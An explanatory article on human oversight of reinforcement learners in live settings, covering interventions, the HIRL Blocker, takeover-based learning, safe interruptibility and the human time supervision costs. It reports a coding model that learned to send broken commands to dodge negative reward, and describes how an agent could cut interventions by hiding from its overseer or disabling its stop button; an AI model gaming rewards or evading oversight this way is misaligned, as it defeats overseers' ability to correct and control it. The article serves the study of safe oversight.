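# Human supervision of reinforcement learners in live environments, and its limits in complex and fast tasks

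## What is a human-supervised reinforcement learner?

A human-supervised reinforcement learner is a program that learns a task by trial and error while a person watches it and can block its actions, replace them or take control. The person is called the overseer, and each such act is an intervention. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. The program, called an agent, chooses actions, receives numbers called rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Nobody shows it the right actions in advance, so it makes errors as it learns. These are harmless in a computer game, but in a live environment, the real setting where the agent is meant to work, they can break equipment, lose money or injure people.

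### A car that learns to steer

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) had an agent drive a Renault Twizy, a 500-kilogram electric two-seater, on a 250-metre stretch of private road with a safety driver in the car. The neural network that chose the actions started with random weights, so the car's first movements were unrelated to the road.

At each step the agent receives a *state*, which describes its situation. In the Twizy, the state was one camera image together with the car's speed and steering angle. The agent then picks an *action*, here a steering angle and a target speed. The *reward* was the car's forward speed, and the run and its rewards ended when the safety driver took control. The agent therefore received the most reward by driving a long way without an intervention. It was not given a definition of a lane. The agent's *policy* is its rule for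 choosing an action in each state.

Researchers write this arrangement down as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value:

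$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ and so on are the rewards that the agent collects, step by step, when it starts in state $s_0$ and follows $\pi$. The value is their average total, with later rewards counting for less. Kendall and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

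An agent that only repeats what has worked so far will never find anything better, so it must also try actions whose results it does not yet know. This is *exploration*. The Twizy explored by adding random noise $x_t$ to the commands its policy would otherwise have sent:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta(\mu - x_t) + \sigma\epsilon_t$$

At every step the noise drifts back towards a mean $\mu$ at a rate $\theta$ and also changes by a random amount $\epsilon_t$ scaled by $\sigma$. Kendall and colleagues had to tune these parameters with the safety driver in mind. A driver can more easily anticipate noise that varies little and returns quickly to its mean, but the agent learns more about what the controls can do when the noise varies more. Human supervision therefore already limits how the agent can explore.

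The agent learned quickly. With random steering, the car went 7.35 metres between interventions, and driving straight ahead at constant speed, it went 22.7 metres. The better of the two agents, which used a compressed version of the camera image, drove the whole road without an intervention after 11 training runs and 15 minutes. Those runs covered 195.5 metres in total, or less than 18 metres each on average. The agent therefore learned mostly from short runs that ended when the driver stepped in or the car passed its limit of 10 km/h. This is tolerable on a private road at jogging pace but would not be on a street with pedestrians.

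### Why a penalty comes too late

The obvious remedy is to make accidents expensive, with a large negative reward for hitting something. To see why this fails to stop the first accident, it helps to look at what the agent actually stores. The Twizy's algorithm was *model-free*: it built no picture of how the world works, and directly estimated a quantity $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward it could expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Between runs, while the safety driver returned the car to its lane, the algorithm went back over stored steps and moved the estimate for each one towards

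$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))$$

which is the reward that followed the step plus the discounted estimate for the situation in which the car then found itself.

Suppose the road runs beside a wall and the car has never turned hard towards it. The estimate for that turn can fall only if the car makes the turn and receives the bad reward, or if the network generalises from a bad result in a situation it treats as similar, perhaps a scrape along a kerb. The agent has no access to the reward function as a formula and receives only the reward for what it has just done, so the size of the penalty matters a great deal, but only after the first collision.

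Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made this the starting point of their work on human intervention in *Trial without Error*. They define a *catastrophic action* as one that the overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may sometimes go too slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian. They deliberately let the overseer decide which actions count as catastrophic. They argue that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will avoid such an action only after trying it or a similar one. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, summarised the work more bluntly, saying that agents must first cause a catastrophe to learn to avoid one. The original wording is more accurate, since an agent can sometimes learn enough from a near miss or a lesser accident.

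Saunders and colleagues also tested penalties alone. In three Atari video games, they defined certain outcomes as catastrophes and penalized an agent for causing them, but did not block it. In Pong, a table tennis game, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and the penalty exceeded anything the agent could win in the rest of the game. The catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games, although an agent facing such a penalty should stop after a few catastrophes. The cause in Pong was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network overwrites old lessons as it learns new ones. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to the forbidden move continued to vary between one in a billion and 0.3. A penalty comes only after a catastrophe, so it cannot prevent the first one, and it may not prevent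 later ones.

There are exceptions, in which the agent is given knowledge it did not learn by acting. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read list of research problems, point out that a person can learn about tigers from a book instead of a live tiger. Designers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, which works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They can also start the agent off by having it imitate a competent person, but Saunders and colleagues warn that any difference between the agent's behaviour and the person's can lead to unsafe actions, and that further trial and error can bring dangerous behaviour back. A *model-based* agent, which learns how its world works, might in principle predict a collision it has never had, much as chemists avoid a compound that nobody has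 ever touched, though its predictions would be only as good as its model.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) found that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of the actions they select. Exploration can cause financial as well as physical damage. *The dangers of reinforcement learning in the real world* (2019), by the consultancy Faculty, gives the hypothetical case of a trading agent that sets off a market crash while trying out a radical strategy.

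### Why anyone trains in the live environment

Because of these dangers, developers let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator wherever they can. Kendall and colleagues built one with randomly generated country roads and used it to find good settings for their algorithm before the Twizy moved. Simulators are worst at reproducing people, particularly how they respond to the system under training. Saunders and colleagues thought it infeasible to simulate humans accurately for many tasks, because people change strategy in response to what the machine does. They added that safety also matters most in tasks that involve people.

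Driving simulators have improved since 2017, but they still have this weakness. Many start from recorded traffic. A learning car soon does something that the recorded car did not, and the other vehicles then have to react to an event that is not in the recording. This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, because learners explore by trying actions that were not recorded. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) aims to measure whether simulated drivers react properly, arguing that popular benchmarks mainly reward resemblance to real traffic and test reactions too little. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) also warns of unsafe or unrealistic behaviour when traffic models serve as reactive road users.

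The same difficulty arises outside driving. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its programming model Composer partly on the responses of real users, and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated coding environments work very well except for the simulated user, because the person who gives Composer instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer that runs its commands. Training on real users removes that source of error.

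### Where the overseer stands

There are three usual points at which a human oversees an agent that learns in the live environment.

The overseer can review each action before it happens. The agent proposes an action, and the person either accepts it or substitutes a safe one. Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), which Saunders and colleagues tested, places a person between the agent and the environment in this way. If no action can proceed without approval, an overseer who looks away causes a delay but no damage. However, the environment has to wait for the overseer's answer, which is practical when a program is deleting a file but not when a car is halfway round a bend.

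Alternatively, the overseer can let the agent act directly and take over on seeing trouble, as the Twizy's safety driver did by touching the brake, throttle or steering. The agent continues unless the overseer intervenes, so an overseer who looks away lets errors through. The overseer also needs enough time to react between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Despite these weaknesses, people commonly supervise physical machines that learn in this way. In the road experiment of *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), takeovers were frequent during the first 10,000 steps and became rarer as the car improved. They jumped again at around 50,000 steps, when the car met pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and by 80,000 it completed its route without help. A change in the surroundings can therefore bring back the overseer's early workload. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), an expert takes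 over before the accident and the agent then practises in a reconstruction of the scene, so the dangerous repetitions don't happen in the real world. As late as October 2026, *UniIntervene++* (2026) described robot-learning systems of this kind as generally leaving the operator to monitor the robot, choose when to intervene and supply the correction.

The third place is at a stop button, which lets the overseer halt the agent but not steer it. The Twizy also had one. Using it takes the least skill, since the overseer need not know the right action. But it protects only where stopping is safe. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, which may cause harm if it suddenly stops acting.

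In all three places, it also matters whether the agent or the teacher starts the exchange. García and Fernández distinguish methods in which the agent asks a teacher for help from methods in which the teacher steps in unasked. When the agent asks, the teacher has much less watching to do, but safety depends on the agent's ability to detect that it needs help.

Feedback after the event is different, even though it also involves a human. A user who rates an answer, or a reviewer who marks a recorded drive as dangerous, can improve the next version of the policy but cannot undo what has already happened. Users' reactions to an edit suggested by Cursor's Composer arrive within about an hour, which is soon enough when a programmer can reject bad code. But Composer once learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those cases and so gave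 no negative reward. Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures, but only after the model had begun behaving that way. For a catastrophic action, such feedback has the same defect as a penalty, because the accident must happen before the policy can learn from it.

### Too many actions, or too fast

Amodei and colleagues described the basic limits of human oversight in 2016, in a short entry on one of six approaches to safe exploration. They argued, without reporting an experiment, that the agent may need to take too many exploratory actions for a person to check them all, or take them too fast for a person to judge.

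These two failures call for different remedies. Suppose an agent needs a million exploratory actions and a person can judge one per second. Checking them all takes about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, which is expensive, but several overseers can share the work. If each action must instead take effect within a millisecond, adding overseers does not help unless somebody can slow the environment down, because no person can judge an action that quickly. People who train robots still face both limits. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, say that fatigue, latency and cost restrict how long and how widely humans can supervise training.

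The 2016 entry names two further requirements. First, the agent must be a good judge of which exploratory actions are risky and which it can safely take alone. If it is, the person has fewer actions to review, because they need to see only the risky ones. But an agent is worst at this judgement when it is new to its environment, which is when it needs it most. Saunders and colleagues set a very high standard for a program that decides when to call the overseer. It must have no false negatives, which means that for every new kind of catastrophe, it must either block the catastrophe itself or make sure a person is watching when it comes up.

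Second, the agent needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Amodei and colleagues note that when a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) is well above the ground, a person or another program could still have time to rescue it after a bad move. According to Saunders and colleagues, the system can in some environments hold back any unfamiliar action until a person has judged it, so nobody has to stand ready all the time. A car in fast traffic has no reliably safe way to wait, because braking, holding its course or changing lanes may each be a mistake.

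## How does an overseer stop an action, and what does the learner learn from it?

In HIRL, no action takes effect until the overseer approves it. The agent observes the state $s$ and proposes an action $a$, and the overseer sees both. If the action is acceptable, the overseer lets it through and the agent receives its ordinary reward. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty $r^*$ in place of the reward that $a^*$ would have earned. In both cases, the system stores $s$ and $a$ with a label that records whether the overseer blocked the action. These labels provide training data for the Blocker, the classifier that later takes over from the person.

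Suppose the agent is playing Pong with its paddle just above the off-limits strip at the bottom of the screen. The agent proposes to move down, but the overseer sends "up" instead. The paddle rises, and the agent receives the penalty as though it had gone down.

Without the penalty, the substitution would mislead the agent. The agent would propose "down", see the paddle go up, and collect whatever reward came next. Saunders and colleagues point out that blocking in effect changes the game's transition function, which determines what follows from each action. In the altered game, moving down near the bottom is harmless, and an agent that had learned this would cause a catastrophe soon after the overseer left. The penalty lets the agent learn that the move is bad without a catastrophe taking place.

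### Two games without a catastrophe

Saunders and colleagues tried this on untrained agents in Pong and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from behind defensive barriers, and the researchers counted shooting one's own barriers as a catastrophe. Two of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four hours and blocked each catastrophic action. The Blocker then took over, and the game ran at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

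Neither agent caused a catastrophe, and both learned to play well. Agents trained without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The supervised agents' record is partly due to the Blocker, which supervised each agent for most of its run. In a third game with more varied catastrophes, the Blocker failed to prevent some of them.

Blocking did not seem to slow learning either, possibly because of which actions were chosen as catastrophes. A good Space Invaders player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, so a ban on hitting the barriers could lower the score. The agent did not appear to use that trick, so the ban did not hurt its score. An overseer's caution would reduce performance more in a task where the best strategy comes close to the forbidden actions.

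The catastrophes were also all locally avoidable, meaning that a different action just before the event could still avert them. A Pong paddle, for example, can always turn back at the edge of the strip. The overseer only had to see that the paddle was about to cross the line and know one move that would prevent it, which took no skill at the game. When a point is lost in Pong, however, the decisive error may lie hundreds of frames back, and by the time a person sees the ball going past, no action will save the point. Saunders and colleagues expect HIRL to be more useful for locally avoidable catastrophes than for others, and note that driving has both kinds.

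A person blocked the comparison agents during the first phase. After that, they received penalties but were no longer blocked, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. They caused far fewer than the agents without oversight, but scored worse than the agents that were still blocked. The comparison is cleaner in Pong, where the penalty was 46 points larger than the best total score an agent could reach. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1. A penalty of −1 cannot outweigh the rewards from a whole game, so the agent might sometimes have had good reason to accept it.

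### Why the protection has to stay

That explanation does not apply to the Pong agent. To find out why it kept going back to the strip, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the still-protected agent tried to enter. The block stopped every attempt, each of which would otherwise have been a catastrophe.

The attempted catastrophes had two possible causes. The agent chose its actions at random according to probabilities set by its network, so even a very unlikely action would come up eventually. Continued learning might also have been damaging what the agent already knew. The researchers could switch off each cause separately. They removed the randomness by having the agent always take its most probable action, and they stopped the learning by setting the learning rate to zero. The table gives the number of attempted catastrophes per episode (one game of Pong).

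| | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent draws its actions at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The ordinary agent attempted the forbidden move about once every 83 games, a rate of 0.012. Removing randomness raised the rate more than sixfold, to one attempt every 13 games, so randomness was not the main cause. Stopping only the learning cut the rate to a quarter, and randomness accounts for the remaining 0.003. With both switched off, the agent made no attempts. The network therefore ranked the forbidden move below the alternatives when it was frozen, and further training would have undone this from time to time. Removing randomness may have raised the rate because, whenever an update briefly makes the forbidden move the most probable one, an agent without randomness takes it every time, while the ordinary agent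 takes it only some of the time.

This is catastrophic forgetting, and the agent's success can cause it. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. Once the agent stays away from the strip, its recent experience contains almost no penalties. Updates that improve its play elsewhere also change the weights that made it avoid the strip, and nothing corrects them until the agent tries the forbidden move again. An unprotected agent therefore has to cause a catastrophe now and then to relearn to avoid them.

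The experiments don't show whether letting the agent replay old experience would fix this. The Pong agent learned only from its latest steps. The Space Invaders agent learned from a store of up to a million past steps, and its unprotected version also kept causing catastrophes, but that may be because the penalty was weak.

A long clean record does not show that the agent can do without protection, because the next update may erase what it has learned. The developers can freeze the agent, which then can't adapt to anything new in its live environment, or they can let it keep learning and leave the protection in place permanently. Saunders and colleagues did the latter, using the Blocker as the protection. The evidence comes from a single game and one learning algorithm, so the rates will not carry over to other systems, but nothing in the mechanism is specific to Pong.

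### What a takeover teaches

A moving car or robot arm usually cannot wait for the overseer to judge an action, so the overseer takes over instead. Researchers have built methods that learn from when the overseer stepped in, what the overseer then did, or both.

The Twizy of 2018 learned only from the timing. A takeover ended the episode, the researchers' word for one run from start to finish. Kendall and colleagues did not set any penalty for this. What hurt was the forward-speed reward that the car could no longer collect. The target for the car's value estimates contains a factor for the end of an episode:

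$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\,(1-d)\,Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))$$

where $d$ is 1 if the step ended the episode and 0 otherwise. At the end of an episode, the whole term for the future disappears. Take a car that earns the same reward $v$ at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an endless drive is worth $v + 0.9v + 0.81v + \dots = 10v$, while the last step before a takeover is worth only $v$. The takeover has cost $9v$. Ten steps earlier it still costs about $3v$, because the loss shrinks by a tenth with each step back. The agent therefore learns to avoid the swerve that made the driver act, and also, more weakly, the drift that led to the swerve.

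This was enough for lane following. The agent that worked from the raw camera image took 35 episodes and 37 minutes, compared with 11 episodes and 15 minutes for the better agent. The raw-image agent still needed one intervention in its test. In the simulator, ending episodes conservatively had given a better policy, which suggests that a safety driver should step in early. The researchers also expected that as the car improved, takeovers would become rare and the agent would have less to learn from.

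*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) went further and used human takeovers as the only source of reward. The step before an intervention earns −1 and every other step earns 0, so the agent needs no separate description of its task. The paper argues that people can often detect a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has judged the situation correctly, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment. A car that learns from the −1 should instead learn to avoid such situations.

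This relies entirely on the person's timing. To measure how much timing matters, the researchers simulated an overseer who uses a reference value $Q^{\text{ref}}$ to compare the action the overseer would take, $a_h$, with the one the agent is taking, $a$.

$$P(\text{intervention} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_h) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

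With $\beta$ at about 0.95, this overseer nearly always steps in when the agent's action is worse by more than a margin $\delta$, and rarely steps in otherwise. In a task with a simulated two-legged walker, the overseer's own walking scored about 20 on a scale where the reference expert scores 100, but the agent reached 103. When the same overseer stepped in at random moments, the agent reached 19. A method that copied the overseer's corrections reached 12. So an agent can become much better than its overseer if the overseer can tell good behaviour from bad. With a real person as overseer, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, and succeeded every time after 20 minutes, including pauses and resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success.

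HIL-SERL, a later system from the same group at Berkeley, also uses what the person does during the takeover. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave the operator a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that steers the arm in three dimensions. The system keeps a demonstration store, which starts with 20 to 30 recorded human demonstrations, and a practice store for experience gathered during training. Human corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own steps go only into the practice store. Each round of training draws equally from the two, so at least half of the training data comes from a person, even if that person rarely intervenes.

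An image classifier gives the robot a reward of 1 when it recognises a finished task and 0 otherwise. The algorithm values a correction by the success it leads to, so the robot can drop a person's clumsy movement once it has found a better one. After 1.5 hours of training, the robot inserted a memory card into a computer's motherboard in every test, in 4.8 seconds on average. A robot that imitated a similar amount of human data succeeded 29% of the time and took 8.3 seconds. The other reported tasks took between one and two and a half hours to train, with similarly high success. The operators intervened often at first and then less and less. They found that the robot improved faster when they made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

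Unlike the HIRL overseer, the HIL-SERL operator was there mainly to get the arm unstuck and show it what to do. In tasks with contact, a conventional controller beneath the learned policy limited the arm's commands, because the robot had to be safe even while it tried random actions. Luo, Xu and colleagues judged real-time corrections impractical for one task, in which the robot had to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, so they gave it 30 recorded demonstrations instead.

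### Results on a car and on robot arms

The 2025 road experiment in *From Learning to Mastery* used both the timing of takeovers and the person's corrections, but no reward. At each takeover, its algorithm, H-DSAC, gives the person's action a target value of +1 and the overruled action −1. For steps without a takeover, which have no label, the algorithm moves the value estimate towards the discounted estimate for the next step, much as in the Twizy. Low values therefore spread back to situations that tend to end in a takeover.

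The car learned on the campus roads of Tianjin University. It needed 80,000 steps before it could complete its route alone, or a little over two hours of driving at ten steps a second. It then also handled a second campus route that it had not trained on.

The accompanying simulator tests give a better idea of how much protection the person provided. The simulated car had about 32 collisions in 50,000 steps under human supervision. The same type of algorithm without a person had about 7,440 in a million steps, roughly twelve times as many per step. A person who drove the simulator alone for 50,000 steps had 23. The supervised learner was almost as safe as its supervisor, but a supervisor who has 23 collisions cannot be expected to prevent all of the learner's.

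Research on robot arms has since tried to get more out of each takeover. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, interpret a takeover as a preference: in this situation, the person's action $a_p$ was better than the robot's. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the preference should still count. Its target is

$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \sigma\big(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a)\big)$$

where $\tilde a$ is what the robot would do now and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. Human guidance fades wherever the robot has caught up. After training, the robot pressed a bell in 100% of tests, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%, all without help. HIL-SERL, on the same robot, managed 98%, 36% and 16%. The 16% is a useful warning about the near-perfect scores in HIL-SERL's own experiments. A method's success rate says a lot about the tasks its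 developers chose, and perhaps also about who tuned it.

Mo and colleagues also changed the instructions for the sandbag so that the operator only moved the arm out of danger and no longer guided it back towards the task. Success fell from 68% to 52%, and from 66% to 30% for a rival method that imitates corrections more closely. An overseer who only prevents harm evidently teaches less than one who also shows the learner what to do next.

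Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, report that their robot learned to pick up a USB plug and insert it with 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. For each situation, their method compares a stored action, often a human correction, with the action the robot would choose, and imitates the one with the higher estimated value. The size of the advantage is uncertain because HIL-SERL's developers needed only two and a half hours for their own version of the USB task. Wang and Wang have announced, but not yet reported, tests to show which part of their method produces the gain.

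In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that a person may need to steer a robot only briefly while it learns. Their two-armed robot learned four tasks, including folding a towel and packing a chain into a box, in under an hour each. While it was learning to insert a screwdriver bit, the operator controlled it for 3.69% of the recorded time and had to watch it for the rest. However, the robot began with a large pretrained model and learned by imitating recorded actions, without rewards. Gu and colleagues also kept only the successful episodes, so the 3.69% excludes any time the operator spent steering in failed attempts.

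### What the tasks have in common

Nearly all of these results come from tasks with short episodes, visible failure and easy resets. The trained HIL-SERL and OHP-RL robots finish most of their tasks in two to eight seconds, and a recorded episode of the screwdriver task lasted about half a minute. When a takeover or a reward comes within seconds of the mistake, the algorithm has few earlier steps to treat as possible causes. Mo and colleagues found that learning became harder as tasks grew longer.

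A person, or even an image classifier, can recognize failure by looking at whether the plug is in the socket. Mo and colleagues saw lower final success rates where success was more ambiguous or variable. An overseer who cannot tell good from bad at a glance will also step in at the wrong moments, and the agent will then learn as the walker did from random interventions.

Researchers partly arrange the resets themselves. Luo, Xu and colleagues counted the memory card as inserted just before its lock clicked shut, so that they could pull it out and start again. The Twizy's safety driver needed about ten seconds to steer the car back to the middle of the road. Easy resets let the robot fail often, usually losing no more than a few seconds per failed attempt. *ReF-HIL* (2026) follows the same pattern on five more robot tasks, with 20 successful demonstrations for each task and then practice under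 human correction.

The Tianjin car is the exception because it drove continuously, without episodes or resets, among people it could have injured. This experiment came closest to a live environment, but it covered only one vehicle at one university, and a person was always ready to take the wheel. Trading systems and power grids can also harm people, and they run without episodes or resets. Nobody can return a market to its state ten seconds earlier, for example.

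### When the agent learns about the overseer

An agent that learns from interventions may also learn unintended responses to them. It may learn to avoid them in ways unrelated to doing the task well, or to rely on them.

Avoidance can look harmless. Kendall and colleagues concede that a car rewarded for distance without a takeover might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in the United Kingdom, where this means crossing oncoming traffic. The problem is clearer in RLIF, where the ideal agent under the reward is one that nobody ever interrupts, whether it achieves this by driving well, by staying where the overseer cannot see it, or by disabling the stop button. A Pong paddle or an arm on a workbench cannot do the last two. The method is sound as long as the agent can reduce interventions only by behaving better, which depends on the actions available to it.

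Some interventions also have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. The Twizy's safety driver sometimes had to stop because another motorist wanted to use the road. An agent that learned from this would have wrongly attributed the stop to its steering. Kendall and colleagues gave the driver an "undo" function, which discarded the episode and restored the network to its earlier state. This simple remedy works if the driver remembers to use it and judges the cause correctly.

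The opposite error is helping the agent too much. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because the algorithm then overestimates the value of the situations involved, especially early in training. Suppose the robot fumbles with a plug, and the operator takes over and inserts it. The agent receives the reward and starts to treat fumbling as a step toward success. In the extreme, it would seek out situations where help usually comes.

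Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute treated both errors as one mathematical problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to expect little reward from going outside, although the designers still want it to fetch boxes when it isn't raining.

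They describe an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy $\pi$ by another policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, which the overseer chooses. In simplified notation, the actions that actually happen follow the mixture

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $I(s)$ says how much the situation calls for an interruption and $\theta_t$ is the chance, at time $t$, that such a call takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite all the interruptions in its history, it ends up with the policy that would be best if no one were ever to interrupt it again. It then has no learned reason either to prevent interruptions or to provoke them.

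Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that differ in a single term. After a step, they move $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the next state, regardless of which action follows. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, which is the overseer's if the overseer interrupts.

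In an invented example, sorting indoors earns 6 and fetching a box from outside earns 10, with no reward for walking to the door and no discounting. Half the time, the overseer interrupts the robot outside and sends it back in, which earns 0. Q-learning values going out at 10, the better of the two outcomes, so the robot goes out. Sarsa values it at 5, the average of what actually happened, so the robot stays in and sorts boxes. Both calculations are correct, but Sarsa's value reflects the interruptions, and the designers would rather the robot did not act on that information.

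Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions. They also proved that ordinary Sarsa is not, but that a small change makes it so. The modified version still carries out the overseer's action, but for its update it draws the next action from its own policy, as if the interruption had not occurred.

The proof describes what the agent learns after unlimited experience, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which is a problem in a live environment. The probability $\theta_t$ that an interruption takes effect must therefore approach 1 gradually, so that the agent still explores the situations in which the overseer would stop it. An overseer who wants no catastrophes cannot allow that exploration. HIRL blocks every action the overseer would stop, starting from the first frame, and so gives up the exploration the guarantee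 requires.

Modern robot systems use both approaches. HIL-SERL computes its targets with an action drawn from the robot's current policy, just as the repaired Sarsa does. Its developers still warn of inflated values, but this doesn't contradict the result for Sarsa, which assumes unlimited experience, because their neural network has had only an hour of practice. Wang and Wang deliberately train their estimates on the rewards that actually followed, including those obtained with human help, so that a good correction counts at once. This may well be part of why their robot learns so fast. It also means that the estimates describe how the robot performs with human help, which is the bias that Orseau and Armstrong set out to remove.

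Their remedy also assumes that an interruption changes the agent's actions but not its rewards. HIRL and RLIF deliberately violate this assumption, HIRL with a penalty and RLIF with a reward of −1. Using Q-learning doesn't solve this problem, because the penalty is part of the reward itself. A designer could drop the penalty and record the overseer's safe action as the one taken, and the agent would then learn nothing about being blocked. This gives up less safety than it might seem to, because forgetting makes permanent protection necessary anyway. But the agent will soon propose the same action again, and someone has to be there to block it.

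## How much human time does supervision take?

In HIRL, the overseer's job ends when the Blocker has enough labelled examples to take over. The human cost of the scheme is therefore the time a person needs to label them, which Saunders and colleagues write as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times N_{\text{all}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the average time a person takes to judge one observation (a state together with the action the agent proposes), and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of observations to label. Most of these are harmless. The Blocker also needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, $N_{\text{cat}}$, which turn up only when the agent attempts a catastrophe. If that happens once in every $\rho$ observations, the person has to go through about $\rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$ observations to collect enough of them:

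$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

In the Pong experiment, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophic examples. Multiplying these figures gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of human time. The total was this low because the forbidden strip was simple to learn and the untrained agent kept trying to enter it.

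### Why a careful agent costs more

After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had mostly learned to stay away from the strip, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Suppose the researchers had begun with an agent that was already this careful, perhaps because it had practised in a similar game. The same 120 examples would then have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

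or about 110 days without a break. In 40-hour weeks, that is well over a year of work to teach a program one line on a screen.

The Blocker learns what to stop only from examples of catastrophic actions. The agent now attempts these 600 times less often, so the overseer has to watch 600 times as long to collect each example. The developers still can't dismiss the overseer, because at ten decisions a second, the rate of the Tianjin car, one attempt in 100,000 observations is about one every three hours.

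A better learning algorithm can therefore increase the human time needed, because it learns sooner to avoid the events needed to train the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that looks for catastrophes while the overseer is there to block them. If one observation in ten were an attempted catastrophe, collecting the Pong labels would take 16 minutes. But the overseer could fail to block any of these attempts, so the method is better suited to a game or a simulator than to a road.

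Dangers can also be rare because they are hard to reach. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the algorithms of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. They assumed that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation. At that speed, a person would need 116 days without a break to check 100 million frames. At the 0.8 seconds measured in Pong, it would take two and a half years. Their estimate of "at least a year" lies between the two. In working years of 2,000 hours, the range is 1.4 to 11 years.

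### What complexity does to each term

A harder task can raise all three terms, and because they multiply, tripling each one makes supervision 27 times as expensive.

Each observation takes longer when there is more to take in. A Pong screen shows two paddles and a ball, and the overseer has to check only one of them against one line. A street takes longer to judge, and a single moment may not be enough. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. To find out what made people step in, the researchers compared the robot's action with the best available one, using a value estimate from a separately trained expert. The robot's actions were about equally good whether or not the person intervened, but before interventions the robot had stopped making progress. These people were judging the robot's behaviour over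 time, so they had to keep watching it. The simulated overseer in RLIF instead reacts to single bad actions, so the effort it appears to save or require may not carry over to real operators.

The number of catastrophic examples needed to train a Blocker grows with the variety of dangers. In Road Runner, the third Atari game that Saunders and colleagues tried, the agent could die in more varied ways, and four and a half hours of labeling were not enough to train a reliable Blocker.

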